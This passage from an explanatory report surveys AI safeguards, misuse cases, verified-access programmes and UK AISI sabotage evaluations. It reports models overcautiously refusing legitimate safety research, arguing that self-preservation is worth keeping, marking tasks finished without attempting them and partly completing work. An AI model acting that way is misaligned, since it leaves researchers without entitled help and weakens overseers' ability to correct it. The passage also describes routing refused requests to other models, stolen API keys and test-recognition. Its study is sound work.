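The same is true of nuclear safety, where one might expect models to be more cautious. *Structured Reasoning for Fault Tree Generation through Schema-Guided Decomposition* (Kim, Souza and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Idaho National Laboratory is developing to write fault trees for reactors. The paper lists the difficulties of using language models for this, such as missing components, inconsistent names and logic that is hard to check, but does not include refusals. However, the researchers have yet to report results from real reactor studies, and their system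 chooses failures from a prepared catalogue instead of asking the model to invent them.

Results were similar for failure mode and effects analysis. In *Use of Large Language Models to Enhance Failure Mode and Effects Analysis*, Nair, Court and colleagues (2026) asked four models how a system that plans radiotherapy for cancer patients could go wrong. The models proposed 190 failures. The researchers discarded 44 as vague or irrelevant and 67 as duplicates, which left 79 that earlier analyses by human experts had missed. The most serious was that staff might skip a quality check because they assumed the software had done it.

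The models described the harms but also rated the dangers too highly. In this method, analysts score each failure from 1 to 10 for how severe it is, how often it occurs and how hard it is to detect, then multiply the three scores. The models' results averaged 110, compared with 36 for the experts, mainly because the models gave higher scores for severity and difficulty of detection.

The strongest indirect evidence comes from *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026), in which models from five developers were given the same work. The method, STPA (Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis), looks for commands that would be dangerous even if every component worked, such as a command to brake that a car's computer sends too late. A program goes through each possible command and prompts the model to explain how it could lead to harm. All five models completed analyses of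 an emergency braking system, a drug infusion pump and a drone's automatic landing system, identifying between 45 and 183 dangerous commands per system on average.

Two of the five, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, were also in the competition study, where they refused 10.2 and 6.6 percent of the students' requests. Refusals at similar rates would probably have left noticeable gaps in the hazard analyses. Tetteh and colleagues report eight gaps for one model, DeepSeek-V3, but attribute them to replies that broke off partway. The comparison suggests that these models refused requests about accidents less often than requests about attacks, although the students' requests differed in many other ways. A few refusals could have gone unnoticed, because the program let a model mark a command as "not applicable" if it gave a reason.

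Even attack trees don't always cause a refusal. *ThreatForest* (Leo, Dykyi et al., 2026) describes a system from Amazon Web Services that reads a program's source code and writes attack trees for its developers, along with suggested defences. Across seven applications, it produced an average of 12 threats and 240 attack steps each. The trees concern an application's design and name techniques an attacker might use. Safeguards tend to be strictest about carrying out attacks, which this system does not do.

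Other work on the subject is also mainly about quality. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025) asked in *AI-assisted HAZOP* whether a model could produce a credible study of a portable water production system. A HAZOP, or hazard and operability study, examines what would happen if each part of a process deviated from its design, for example if the flow stopped. A review of AI in failure analysis, *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (2025), lists inconsistent risk scores and the need for human checking as the drawbacks of language models.

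These studies make it unlikely that the models they used routinely refused ordinary hazard analysis, but they are a poor guide to how often refusals happen, because none of the researchers set out to count them. An engineer who gets a refusal can reword the request and carry on without recording the refusal, and Nair's team deliberately let each member try different prompts. A team that could get no help from a model would also have had little to publish. And for most of the systems studied, such as brakes and medical pumps, an accident is a much more obvious concern than sabotage.

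Nobody appears to have given models a collection of real fault trees and failure tables and counted the refusals. The closest substitutes are the students' requests, which concern attacks, and the court judgments, which are real professional documents about harm but contain no engineering. The lack of testing matters most where safety and security overlap. A thorough hazard analysis of a refinery may include both disaster planning, which Anthropic's rules for Fable 5 allow, and a security assessment of the emergency shutdown, which they block. There are no published figures on how often a safeguard would let an engineer finish such an analysis.

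## What the record, the answer and the person can add

Some requests stay ambiguous no matter how carefully a safeguard analyzes them. Anthropic gives the examples of work on a live vaccine or a venom-based drug such as captopril. At the dangerous stage of that work, an honest scientist and a poisoner may need exactly the same help.

A safeguard then needs evidence from outside the request. That evidence can come from the rest of the user's activity, the harm the answer could do, or who is asking.

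### Five biology projects

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes five real cases of this kind. In one, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application. The applicants wanted to make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and escape the immune system. Such work can help in designing vaccines but can also produce a more dangerous virus. The applicants seemed to be civilians but planned to do the work at a military institute.

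Another researcher spent several weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Such work could help health agencies recognise a pandemic strain early, but it could also help someone make one. Claude took about an hour to draft a third user's grant application for research on how relatives of the smallpox virus disable the immune system. The last two projects involved venoms and toxins, largely for medical purposes such as new painkillers, so they closely resemble the work that led to captopril.

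In *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Volz reported for The New York Times that Anthropic had disrupted "several potential plots" but could not determine whether the research was legitimate. Anthropic itself uses milder wording, calling the people involved working scientists and not asserting that they intended harm.

The classifiers also did less than that headline suggests. They blocked the grant request for the mosquito-borne virus, but the research continued, and Claude later helped edit its write-ups. They confined the bird-flu researcher to Anthropic's weakest models. They did not block the smallpox-related application, which focused on weakening a virus, and they let the venom and toxin projects go ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed them to keep novices from making known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

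Anthropic later banned the accounts without having to determine the users' intent. The users were in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude and had disguised their location. For the venom and toxin projects, that was the stated reason for the ban. This clearly broke the rules, but it is weak evidence of a harmful purpose, because an honest scientist in one of those countries has no permitted way to use Claude.

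Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet programme that employed thousands of researchers and ultimately aimed to produce biological weapons. Most of the researchers believed they were doing basic or defensive research, so if asked what it was for, they could have given an honest but wrong answer.

### The record

Account-level review means examining many requests together, along with details such as how the user registered and connected. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company learns of suspicious activity from automated tools, its own staff and outside partners. Investigators then work out what the user was doing and, if possible, who the user was.

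This can reveal harm that no single request contains. One studio used Claude to run more than 4,700 invented personas on dating apps. In two weeks, these personas talked to at least 25,000 people. Each chat looked like ordinary role-play, and nothing in it showed that the customer was paying to talk to a machine. In another case, a Russian buyer used Claude to obtain goods with military uses through other countries. Anthropic found this hard to detect because each request, such as one for a price quote, was routine.

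The record can also help clear people. An engineer who asks only how a float switch can stick gives a safeguard little evidence of intent. But the same account may contain forty other rows of the failure table, with a column for what prevents each failure. Faking that table takes far more effort than adding a sentence about one's good intentions, which the competition study showed to be of little use anyway. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* says the company is working on classifiers that consider "account trust signals".

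A long record can also mislead. Suppose one user in 10,000 is an attacker, and attackers are twice as likely as other users to send a certain kind of request. One such request doubles the odds that the user is an attacker, to about 1 in 5,000. If every such request were independent evidence, ten would raise the chance to about 9 percent and twenty to about 99 percent.

Requests from one person are rarely independent. An engineer analysing a refinery may ask two hundred questions about how parts fail, all for the same innocent reason. A reviewer who treated each one as separate evidence would soon be sure that the engineer was a saboteur. Reviewers can therefore learn much less from the number of alarming requests than from whether they fit together as a plausible piece of work, and judging that takes a person or a very good model.

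A search by Anthropic gives some idea of how often people under suspicion turn out to be innocent. The company reviewed 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. The five published cases can't show how often reviews disturb innocent users, because Anthropic chose them as notable examples of misuse.

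Review is also slow compared with the work it is meant to stop. The bird-flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, and the smallpox-related grant application took an hour. A ban does not undo the answers already given, and it may not last long. The researchers studying the mosquito-borne virus reached Claude through an outside platform whose operator returned within days of being banned.

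That operator also sent biology questions to other companies' models when Claude was likely to refuse them, so no single company had the whole record. Claude had written much of the software that did this, because the operator presented the job as a way to reduce over-refusal. The smallpox-related application came through a reseller whose account served more than a dozen unrelated customers. A reviewer who judged that account as a single user would have blamed each customer for what the others did.

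### What the record costs in privacy

A company can review past requests only if it keeps records of them. Anthropic requires 30 days of data retention for requests to its Fable models, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya warns that this may deter privacy-conscious users.

That drawback is unusually serious for safety work, because the documents are often confidential for good reason. In 2000, the US government let visitors take notes on chemical plants' worst-case analyses but not copy them. Pasting such an analysis into a chatbot puts a copy on another company's computers, where it could also be stolen.

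Developers may also use what they find. Anthropic writes that researchers inadvertently disclose secrets valuable for defending against biological threats, and it shared its findings on the mosquito-borne virus with government authorities. Few people would object to that when a case involves a possible weapon, but a company whose hazard analysis contains trade secrets or reveals an embarrassing weakness in its plant might reasonably hesitate to submit it.

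Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control. The organisations could then make the record available for review without handing over a permanent copy, although someone would still have to read the parts that automated checks flag.

### The answer

OpenAI tried another approach with GPT-5 in August 2025. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model to judge the harm in its answer instead of guessing the user's intent.

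OpenAI's earlier model o3 was given two versions of a question about the electrical set-up for igniting a small firework charge from a distance. It answered one in full, with specific figures, and refused the other, which asked for the same information but sounded more like a request for instructions. A refusal-trained model has to classify a request as acceptable or not, so a small change in wording can switch its response from a full answer to a refusal.

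Safe-completion training has two stages. In the first, the model learns from examples that apply OpenAI's written safety rules. It learns to choose between a full answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that offers an alternative. In the second, it writes its own answers, and two other models score each one between 0 and 1 for helpfulness and safety. The training reward is the product of the two scores:

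reward = helpfulness × safety

With invented scores for the firework question, the options might compare like this:

| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| General guidance and where to find the rest | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

Because the safety and helpfulness scores are multiplied, a seriously unsafe answer earns a low reward however helpful it is. A bare refusal also earns less than a safe answer that offers more help. For a harmless question, a full answer scores well on both and earns the highest reward.

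OpenAI changed its rules on wrongdoing so that they depend on whether the answer would make a crime materially easier, rather than on whether the request sought, or closely resembled, advice for committing one. A model may now give a broad overview of the methods car thieves commonly use, which is similar to what the worried shopkeeper in OpenAI's older example wanted to know about shoplifting. Stated intent still matters, so the model should refuse even general information to somebody who says they want to blow up a building.

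### How well safe-completions work

Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model, differing only in their safety training, and tested them on about 9,000 sensitive requests from ChatGPT users. The version given safe-completion training answered dual-use requests more safely than the other and was about as safe on the rest. Its answers were also more helpful, by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious requests but only slightly for dual-use and harmless ones.

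The large gain is weak evidence that users got more of what they asked for, because the scale gave a bare refusal the lowest mark. A model could gain a point or more by adding safety advice or suggesting an alternative, even if it still didn't provide what the user wanted. The small gain on dual-use requests is a better guide to what an engineer could expect.

Human reviewers saw a clearer improvement. They compared answers to 2,000 requests, all on subjects related to illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written which:

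| Comparison | Judged safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Test model with safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| Test model trained to refuse | 87% | 30% |
| GPT-5 | 90% | 56% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |

GPT-5 and o3 differ in many other ways, so the upper pair is the better test of the method. The reviewers, whom OpenAI recruited for their record on general knowledge work, may not have noticed when an answer left out something a specialist needed.

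The new models' mistakes tended to be milder. In a biology test, 14.7 percent of GPT-5's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7 percent of o3's. In dual-use work, some errors are inevitable, and their severity matters as much as their number.

Safe-completions suit a high-level hazard analysis. A model could draw the whole flooded-basement tree without giving any practical instructions, so it would not need to know whether the user was the owner or a saboteur. A saboteur would still learn something from the tree, which a rule against practical instructions allows.

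The method works less well as an analysis gets more detailed, as the firework example shows. GPT-5 declined to give the electrical figures or calculate the probability of a misfire. It offered a checklist of questions for the supplier and a template without numbers, which the user could fill in from the manufacturer's data. An unexploded charge is a hazard to a display crew, and its probability is the kind of number used as a basic input to a fault tree. GPT-5's answer was still reasonable, since an engineer should get failure rates from the manufacturer, not from a chatbot.

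Security staff have no such alternative. Hugging Face's team needed a list of the stolen access keys, and a general account of how intruders steal keys would have been safe but useless to them. Judging the output cannot distinguish a defender from a thief here, because both would want the same answer.

OpenAI has since added another route for people who need such answers. Its Trusted Access for Cyber programme launched in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained further tiers, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*.

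### The person

Verified access replaces an unsupported claim about the user with one that somebody has checked. The user submits evidence of their identity and work, and the developer loosens some safeguards if it is satisfied. OpenAI's programme is now part of a product called Daybreak, with a Blue and a Red tier. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has three:

| Tier | Who can apply | Work it is meant to allow |
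|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Defense Access | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming suspected flaws |
| Anthropic Red Team Access | Organisations, up to 75 users | Authorised penetration testing and writing exploits |
| Anthropic Specialized Access | Organisations, up to 25 users | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids |
| OpenAI Daybreak Blue | Individuals and organisations | Incident response, malware analysis, checking repairs |
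| OpenAI Daybreak Red | Organisations | Advanced authorised security testing and research |

To get Defense Access, an individual needs a paid account and a government identity document, and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must give its registration details and confirm that it has certain security controls. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, which is quicker than the wait that put off techtipsy. That is still too long for a company that has just discovered a break-in, so defenders have to apply before they need access.

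Red Team Access requires much more evidence. A company's own red team has to document its security programme, show its members' qualifications or past work, and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access.

No tier removes all the safeguards. Anthropic still prohibits extortion, physical damage and any request with a stated malicious intent. Both companies warn that the safeguards may block approved users' legitimate work.

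The programmes leave out some models too. Anthropic's covers recent Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models but not Fable, so an approved user who finds Fable too restrictive has to switch to Mythos, the same underlying model with different safeguards. OpenAI reduces refusals for Blue users on GPT-6 Sol and several older models, but generally not on GPT-6 Astra or the newer GPT-6.2 models, which require Red approval. Only Red users can use its specialised cybersecurity models, and the latest, GPT-6 Cyber, also requires separate approval.

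Biologists have had less choice. In August 2026, Anthropic said that researchers in biology and chemistry would be limited to Opus models while it worked with the US government on access to Mythos. Its Life Sciences Verification Program now offers verified organisations Mythos, Opus and Sonnet with looser biology safeguards, for their own research and development. OpenAI's Life Science Research Special Access Program is for selected institutions that have service agreements with the company. OpenAI admits that its standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

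### The case for checking identity

Verification can change the odds in a way that a free claim cannot. Suppose a model gets 10,000 requests for help with red-teaming, of which 100 come from attackers. If 95 percent of the honest requests come from people who pass the check, and 2 percent of the harmful ones do, the requests divide like this:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
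| Verified | 2 | 9,405 | about 1 in 4,700 |
| Not verified | 98 | 495 | about 1 in 6 |

If letting a harmful request through does 1,000 times as much damage as blocking a harmless one, a developer should block any request with more than about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful. Without verification, every request in this example has a 1 in 100 chance, so the developer should block them all. Verification lets the developer answer 95 percent of the honest requests and still block 98 percent of the harmful ones.

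The same calculation explains why higher tiers require more evidence. If a more capable model, or a more dangerous kind of help, made answering a harmful request 10,000 times as damaging as wrongly blocking a legitimate one, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 10,000. Even the verified requests would then be too risky to answer without a stricter check.

The newsletter AppSec Santa (2026) describes a security researcher with a good record whom Anthropic's safeguards blocked in the morning and the company approved three hours later. The newsletter concluded that the block had been right, because the safeguard had no information at that point about who was asking.

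Anthropic goes further in its misuse report, arguing that a classifier cannot both allow beneficial work and prevent harm in highly technical dual-use fields, and that verified access is therefore the only safe way to offer the most advanced biology capabilities. The five cases support the first claim well, but their support for the second is weaker because none of them tested a verification programme and several of the researchers worked at seemingly genuine institutions.

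### Who gets left out

In the example above, the chance of harm from an unverified request rises from 1 in 100 to 1 in 6, although nobody's behaviour has changed. As verification improves, everyone outside it looks more suspicious, and developers have more reason to be strict with them. This harms honest users who can't get verified.

Independent researchers can apply only for the lowest tier at either company. A small testing firm can apply for Red Team Access, but without an industry accreditation or similar proof, it must have been registered for at least a year, employ at least two certified testers and show evidence of recent work. These are sensible ways to tell a real firm from a fake one, but they also mean that a skilled tester who has just started a business works under stricter safeguards than established competitors, even on the same models.

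Students have a similar problem. In the small number of early cases AppSec Santa knew of, approval seemed to depend on public work tied to an organisation, such as conference talks and published reports of flaws, which students are the least likely to have. Their universities can apply for them, and OpenAI's terms for its biology programme allow scientific education if an institution supervises it, but someone learning alone has no institution to vouch for them.

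Safety engineers may also fit the categories badly. One hazard analysis may cover both an intruder who disables a refinery's emergency shutdown and the poisonous gas that escapes as a result. A consultant who analyses hazards for several refineries needs Anthropic's separate approval for client work if the job calls for the looser cybersecurity safeguards. But the cybersecurity programme leaves the safeguards on toxic chemicals in place, and the life sciences programme is not meant for oil companies.

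Foreign applicants face questions that have little to do with their own conduct. An earlier version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, from October 2026, listed reasons for turning an organisation down, including the legal environment where it operates, the risk that someone could compel it to share access, and a customer base of mainly military, intelligence or police agencies. These are real risks, as Biopreparat illustrates, but a hospital's security team cannot change its country's laws. The current version no longer includes the list, so applicants know less about why they might be turned down.

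### Stolen accounts and trusted people

A verified account is worth more to a thief than an ordinary one. The misuse report describes criminals who broke into companies and stole their keys for AI models. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The activity would have appeared under a legitimate customer's name.

Both companies now require better account security from verified users. Defense Access organisations must replace their keys at least every seven days, which would have shortened that attack unless the thieves could also steal the replacement. From 15 December 2026, they can no longer use long-lived keys. OpenAI requires individuals to sign in with a physical security key or something similar. Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access* gave the deadline as 1 September, but OpenAI's page gives existing users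 until 1 October.

Stronger account security does not stop verified users from misusing their own accounts. One criminal in the misuse report claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies that the same person had broken into and extorted. Anthropic invites people who earn such rewards, among others, to apply for Defense Access. If the claim is true, this attacker had a record that would have supported an application.

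Knowing who someone is also reveals little about an individual request. A check could have confirmed the identity of the competition student who wanted a tool for trying default passwords, but not whose network the tool would attack. Red teams promise that the owner has approved each test. Their promise is more credible than an anonymous user's because Anthropic can expel them if it finds that a test wasn't approved, but it has to look at what they do to find that out.

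This is why Anthropic generally requires verified users to let it retain their data, and why *Know Your Scientist* (2026), a proposal for biology, combines identity checks with continuing review. The idea comes from banks, which check who their customers are and then watch for suspicious transactions. An identity check alone would miss a researcher who gradually turned to harmful work, and monitoring alone could reveal the harm but not who was responsible. Using both means that the defenders who get the most help also give up the most privacy.

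*Know Your Scientist* would leave much of the vetting to research institutions, which already check their staff and review dangerous experiments. That makes sense where the institution is trustworthy, and it would spare scientists more bureaucracy. It would not have resolved the case of the mosquito-borne virus, because the military institute might well have vouched for its researchers, and Anthropic was worried partly about the institute itself.

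## When the research is about AI itself

Identity checks and account reviews help a developer decide whether a user means harm. They are less useful to people who study AI models, because a model may recognise that a researcher means no harm and still refuse, citing disagreement with the research.

AI safety researchers study how AI systems could cause harm and how to prevent it. They often write a scenario in which a model could deceive its users without being caught, then test whether it does. The scenario has to look real to the model, so the researchers invent a company, its staff and its files. Unlike a fault tree, which only describes a failure such as a flood, this kind of test actually deceives the model. The distinction between using harmful language and mentioning it is therefore little help to a safeguard, because the researcher does intend to mislead.

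Other researchers test AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI was running a test of this kind when its models broke into Hugging Face. To build such a test, researchers need realistic targets and a way to recognise a successful attack, so their requests look much like an attacker's.

Researchers also train models to behave differently. If a model tends to resist being switched off, its developer needs examples of both that behaviour and the preferred one, and may ask another model to write them. Unlike an engineer repairing a pump, a researcher who uses Claude to help retrain Claude needs the cooperation of the system being changed.

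### A simulated AI company

Much of the evidence on how models respond to such requests comes from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) examined whether models would sabotage safety research by deliberately doing it badly while appearing to help. This is a practical danger because AI companies already use models for research. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* gives the examples of a model hiding bugs in monitoring tools or poisoning a later model's training data.

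The researchers tested Claude Opus 4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5, and found no confirmed cases of sabotage. An automated judge flagged a few runs, but every flagged run that people reviewed was a false alarm. In most of these, the model had given a reasonable justification for an imperfect choice.

Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview refused so often that refusals became one of the study's main findings, though they were not its main subject. Opus 4.1 refused much less often, and GPT-5 hardly at all.

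The tests took place in a simulation. The model under test received instructions that described it as a coding assistant inside Anthropic, with tools modelled on those of Claude Code. A second model, also Sonnet 4.5, simulated everything else. It wrote the user's messages and made up the result whenever the first model opened a file or ran a program. The researchers built each scenario from four choices:

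| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Aim of the research | Change a safety-related behaviour, such as self-preservation, or make an ordinary improvement, such as better maths |
| Task | For example, writing training data, summarising experiments or choosing a monitor |
| Model to be changed | The model under test or a different one |
| Supervision | A user takes part, or the model works alone |

The aim of the research had the largest effect. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview refused far more often when a task served one of the safety-related aims than when it served an ordinary one. One of those aims was to reduce false positives by stopping models from reporting wrongdoing to the authorities when none had occurred.

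It made no overall difference whether the research would change the model under test or a different one. This counts against the idea that the models refused in order to protect themselves, although Souly and colleagues note that a model might still expect a different model to replace it.

The institute later reran its tests, and Anthropic published the results in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In that run, Sonnet 4.5 refused safety research tasks in 62 percent of interactions and Opus 4.5 in 60 percent.

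In the original study, the researchers chose safety-related aims that were likely to provoke unusual behaviour, based on how Sonnet 4.5 and an earlier version of the Opus 4.5 preview had responded. These rates therefore do not mean that the two models would refuse most safety research. The comparison with GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 is also somewhat unfair, because the researchers did not tailor the aims to those models.

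The refusal rates also depend on the counting method. After a refusal, the second model could rewind the conversation and try a different approach, so one scenario could contain several attempts. Suppose a model refuses twice and then helps on the third attempt. Its refusal rate is zero if only the last attempt counts, 100 percent if any refusal counts, and 67 percent if all attempts count equally. Souly and colleagues recorded all three measures.

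The second model caused some of the refusals. It was told to look for sabotage by convincing the model under test that the task was against that model's interests, and it sometimes made an innocent task look suspicious. In one case, it turned work on mathematical ability into work on solving pupils' homework for them. When the second model didn't have those instructions, Sonnet 4.5 refused less of the ordinary research, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused slightly more.

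Letting the models reason before answering had little effect on Sonnet 4.5 and slightly reduced refusals by the Opus 4.5 preview. In its written reasoning, the preview sometimes considered refusing, then concluded that it was overthinking the wider implications and should simply do the task.

Some refusals were also close decisions. When the two models worked alone, they often marked a task as finished without attempting it. The test then sent a standard notice that asked them to continue but included no new information about the research. After a few of these notices, the models sometimes reconsidered whether the task was harmful and did it.

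### Misreading the aim and objecting to it

A model that refuses safety research may have mistaken it for something harmful, or may have understood the research and objected to it. The two causes are easy to confuse because the researcher gets a refusal either way, but they need different remedies.

Anthropic reports that a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 to write software that would make the questions in a safety test look like ordinary use, for instance by removing labels and adding an invented user history. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, so disguising the questions makes the test more accurate. Claude misread the request and refused, writing that the software would help "defeat safety evaluations", although it was meant to improve them.

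Anthropic then examined the model's internal activity as it read the request. Before Claude began to answer, patterns associated with harmful requests and with deception appeared around the words about the tested model being unable to tell. Anthropic concluded that Claude had internally classified the task as harmful. Zhao and colleagues, by contrast, studied refusals of requests that the models did not internally represent as harmful.

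Claude's explanation made so little sense that Anthropic wondered whether it was a cover story. Anthropic found no sign of concealment beyond the patterns already present while Claude was reading the request.

However, the deception patterns are weak evidence that the model misread the request. The request does describe a deception, so the patterns might appear even in a model that understood the research. The written explanation is stronger evidence because it gets the purpose of the software backwards.

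Anthropic attributes many of these refusals to wording that is common in attempted misuse, such as justifying a request before anyone has questioned it. This fits the small experiment in which adding "for AI safety research" made two models refuse more often. Every prompt in Anthropic's own test of such refusals described the user's background and the larger project. If such explanations make a model more likely to refuse, the test may overstate how often it refuses researchers who simply ask for what they need.

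Most of the explanations Souly and colleagues describe are objections. Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus 4.5 preview often wrote that a model's self-preservation is valid in some circumstances and worth keeping, or that models should be able to report wrongdoing when they think it appropriate. These answers show that the models understood what the research was for.

When a task would change the model under test, the two models sometimes wrote that an AI system should not take part in its own training without human approval and oversight. They also called some tasks too broad because the changes would directly affect training data or models already in use. In those cases, they sometimes offered recommendations and left the work to people at Anthropic.

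Each of these reasons calls for a different response:

| Stated reason for refusing | What might change the answer |
|---|---|
| The work would defeat safety tests | A correct understanding of its purpose |
| Self-preservation or reporting wrongdoing is sometimes right | Training the model to help despite disagreeing |
| An AI should not help to train itself | Evidence that the responsible people have approved |
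| The change is too broad | A narrower task, or the same evidence of approval |

A model that recognised intent better would avoid the mistake in the first row, but the other refusals could remain. It might even refuse some research more often, because it would more reliably recognise projects that aim to reduce self-preservation. Verified access has a similar limit. It can establish that a user works for a government institute, but a model may still object to the institute's research.

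Asking for human approval is the easiest of these objections to defend. A research assistant that alters its successor's training data could do lasting damage, so a developer may well want it to check first. But a model can rarely tell whether somebody has already approved the work. In the supervised scenarios, the models sometimes replied that Anthropic should approve the work even though the user requesting it appeared to be an Anthropic employee.

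A refusal to help reduce self-preservation is harder to defend. Developers may get this behaviour wrong and need to correct it. If AI research assistants help only with changes that fit their existing values, mistakes in those values become harder to fix. An open refusal is still much better than sabotage, because the researcher knows the work is not done and can find another way to do it.

Souly and colleagues identified the objections by reading the models' answers and reasoning, but the reason a model gives for refusing may not be the real cause. Neither they nor Anthropic reports how many refusals came from misreadings and how many from objections. Anthropic emphasises misreadings and the institute emphasises objections, possibly only because they used different tasks.

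Two refusals that the institute's staff encountered show how hard it can be to tell whether a model objects to research or misunderstands it. In one, a researcher asked Sonnet 4.5 to reformat text describing the study's scenarios. The model refused, saying it did not want to help with research that involved deception or measured harmful capabilities. This reads like an objection, because the model had recognised the text as research. But people measure harmful capabilities to prevent harm, so the model may also have misunderstood the purpose of the study.

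The refusal protected nobody in either case, because the researcher already had the text and a tidier copy would have been no more dangerous. A safeguard that assessed the harm in the answer, as OpenAI's safe-completions do, would have had little basis for blocking it.

The other researcher was using Claude Code to edit records of tests so that models would report being in real use. Sonnet 4.5 refused at first, citing concerns about tricking models and damaging the integrity of tests. It agreed after the researcher added a file explaining why the work mattered, but the Opus 4.5 preview refused even with the file. We can't tell from Sonnet's change of course whether the explanation corrected a misunderstanding or answered an objection. Souly and colleagues describe such incidents as rare.

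### Fewer refusals in later models

After the institute reported the refusals, Anthropic reproduced them and tried to reduce them in Claude Opus 4.6. It tested the models with single requests for help with safety research in a programming setting. The refusal rate fell from around 60 percent for the previous generation to 14 percent for Opus 4.6. In the part of the system card that reports this improvement, Anthropic does not say what it changed.

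In the institute's three working days of testing, Opus 4.6 refused 26 percent of safety research tasks, compared with 62 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and 60 percent for Opus 4.5. Its refusals suggested less suspicion of the user, and it accepted explanations more readily. It often completed the technical work while stating that it disapproved of the research.

Opus 4.6 thus seems to have misread fewer requests. It still had objections, but they led to fewer refusals. Even so, it refused safety research more often than the same tasks with ordinary aims.

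Working under protest may be the most useful way for a model to disagree. The researcher gets the help and also learns of the objection, which anyone studying the model's values would want to know. But the researcher has to trust the model to do the work properly even though it disapproves, so the absence of sabotage in these tests matters for refusals too.

In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model refused 18 percent of test requests, up from 12 percent for Opus 4.6. (The earlier card had given Opus 4.6's rate as 14 percent, and the later one does not explain the difference.) Most of Mythos Preview's refusals were partial, meaning it engaged with the request and offered to do the parts it considered safe.

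UK AISI had expanded its study to 297 scenarios, in all of which the model worked alone. Its *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* reports that Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 almost never refused to help. The full paper of the same name, by Kirk, Souly and colleagues, adds that all four models tested (those two, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6) sometimes completed only part of a task.

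Different ways of counting partial refusals probably explain much of the gap between the two results for Mythos Preview. Anthropic's 18 percent includes partial refusals, while the institute's near-zero rate seems to leave out tasks the model only partly completed. The tasks also differed.

The institute later reported partial refusals separately. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published in July, includes its results for five models:

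| Model | Safety research tasks partly refused |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 18.1% |
| Opus 5 | 11.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | 9.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 7.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 7.2% |

Opus 5 never refused a task completely, but it had slightly more partial refusals than Opus 4.8, the model it replaced.

A partial refusal could do more damage than a complete one if the researcher overlooks what was left out. Suppose a model writes the software that disguises test questions but omits the invented user history. The software would run, but the tested model might recognise the questions as tests more easily, which would make the results less reliable. The researcher can fill the gap if the first model discloses the omission.

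The institute also tested the models without separate safety classifiers, so these figures apply only to the models themselves. A researcher's requests to one of the Fable models have to pass the classifiers too, and Anthropic also restricted some work on AI development when it launched Fable 5.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, has no separate section on refusals of safety research. It reports that Mythos 5.1 rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but, as with hazard analysis, a low average can hide a higher rate in one field.

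### When models recognise the test

The fall in refusals would mean less if models helped only because they had recognised a test. UK AISI found that all four models in its larger study could reliably distinguish its scenarios from real use when asked. The Opus 4.7 preview, one of the two models that almost never refused, also mentioned unusually often, without being asked, that it might be in a test.

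A model may be able to recognise a test without mentioning it. Opus 4.6 mentioned being tested in only 2.3 percent of the institute's interactions, compared with about 11 percent for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. But when the institute showed it two conversations and asked which was the test, it chose correctly 80 percent of the time. Opus 4.5 was correct 72 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.5 was correct 62 percent of the time, where guessing would average 50 percent.

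A model that recognises a sabotage test would be expected to behave better in it, so the test would probably underestimate sabotage. Errors in measuring refusals could go either way. A model might help more than usual if it inferred that the test was about helpfulness, and refuse more than usual if it inferred that the test was checking whether it could be tricked into doing harm. When Souly and colleagues searched for signs that a model suspected a test, they also counted suspicions that the user was trying to manipulate it, which could easily lead to a refusal.

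Some of this suspicion may also occur in real work. In the first study, the researchers took ordinary programming tasks from the institute's use of Claude Code and ran them through the simulation. The models could barely tell the simulated versions from the originals, and the best model got 62 percent right. They recognised the safety research scenarios as simulated much more easily, often citing the tasks' sensitivity.

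Real safety research is sensitive too. If a model becomes suspicious because a task involves reducing another model's self-preservation, it would probably do so whether or not the task was real, so refusals caused by that suspicion would be a reasonable guide to what researchers will encounter. Souly and colleagues make a similar argument about their tests in general.

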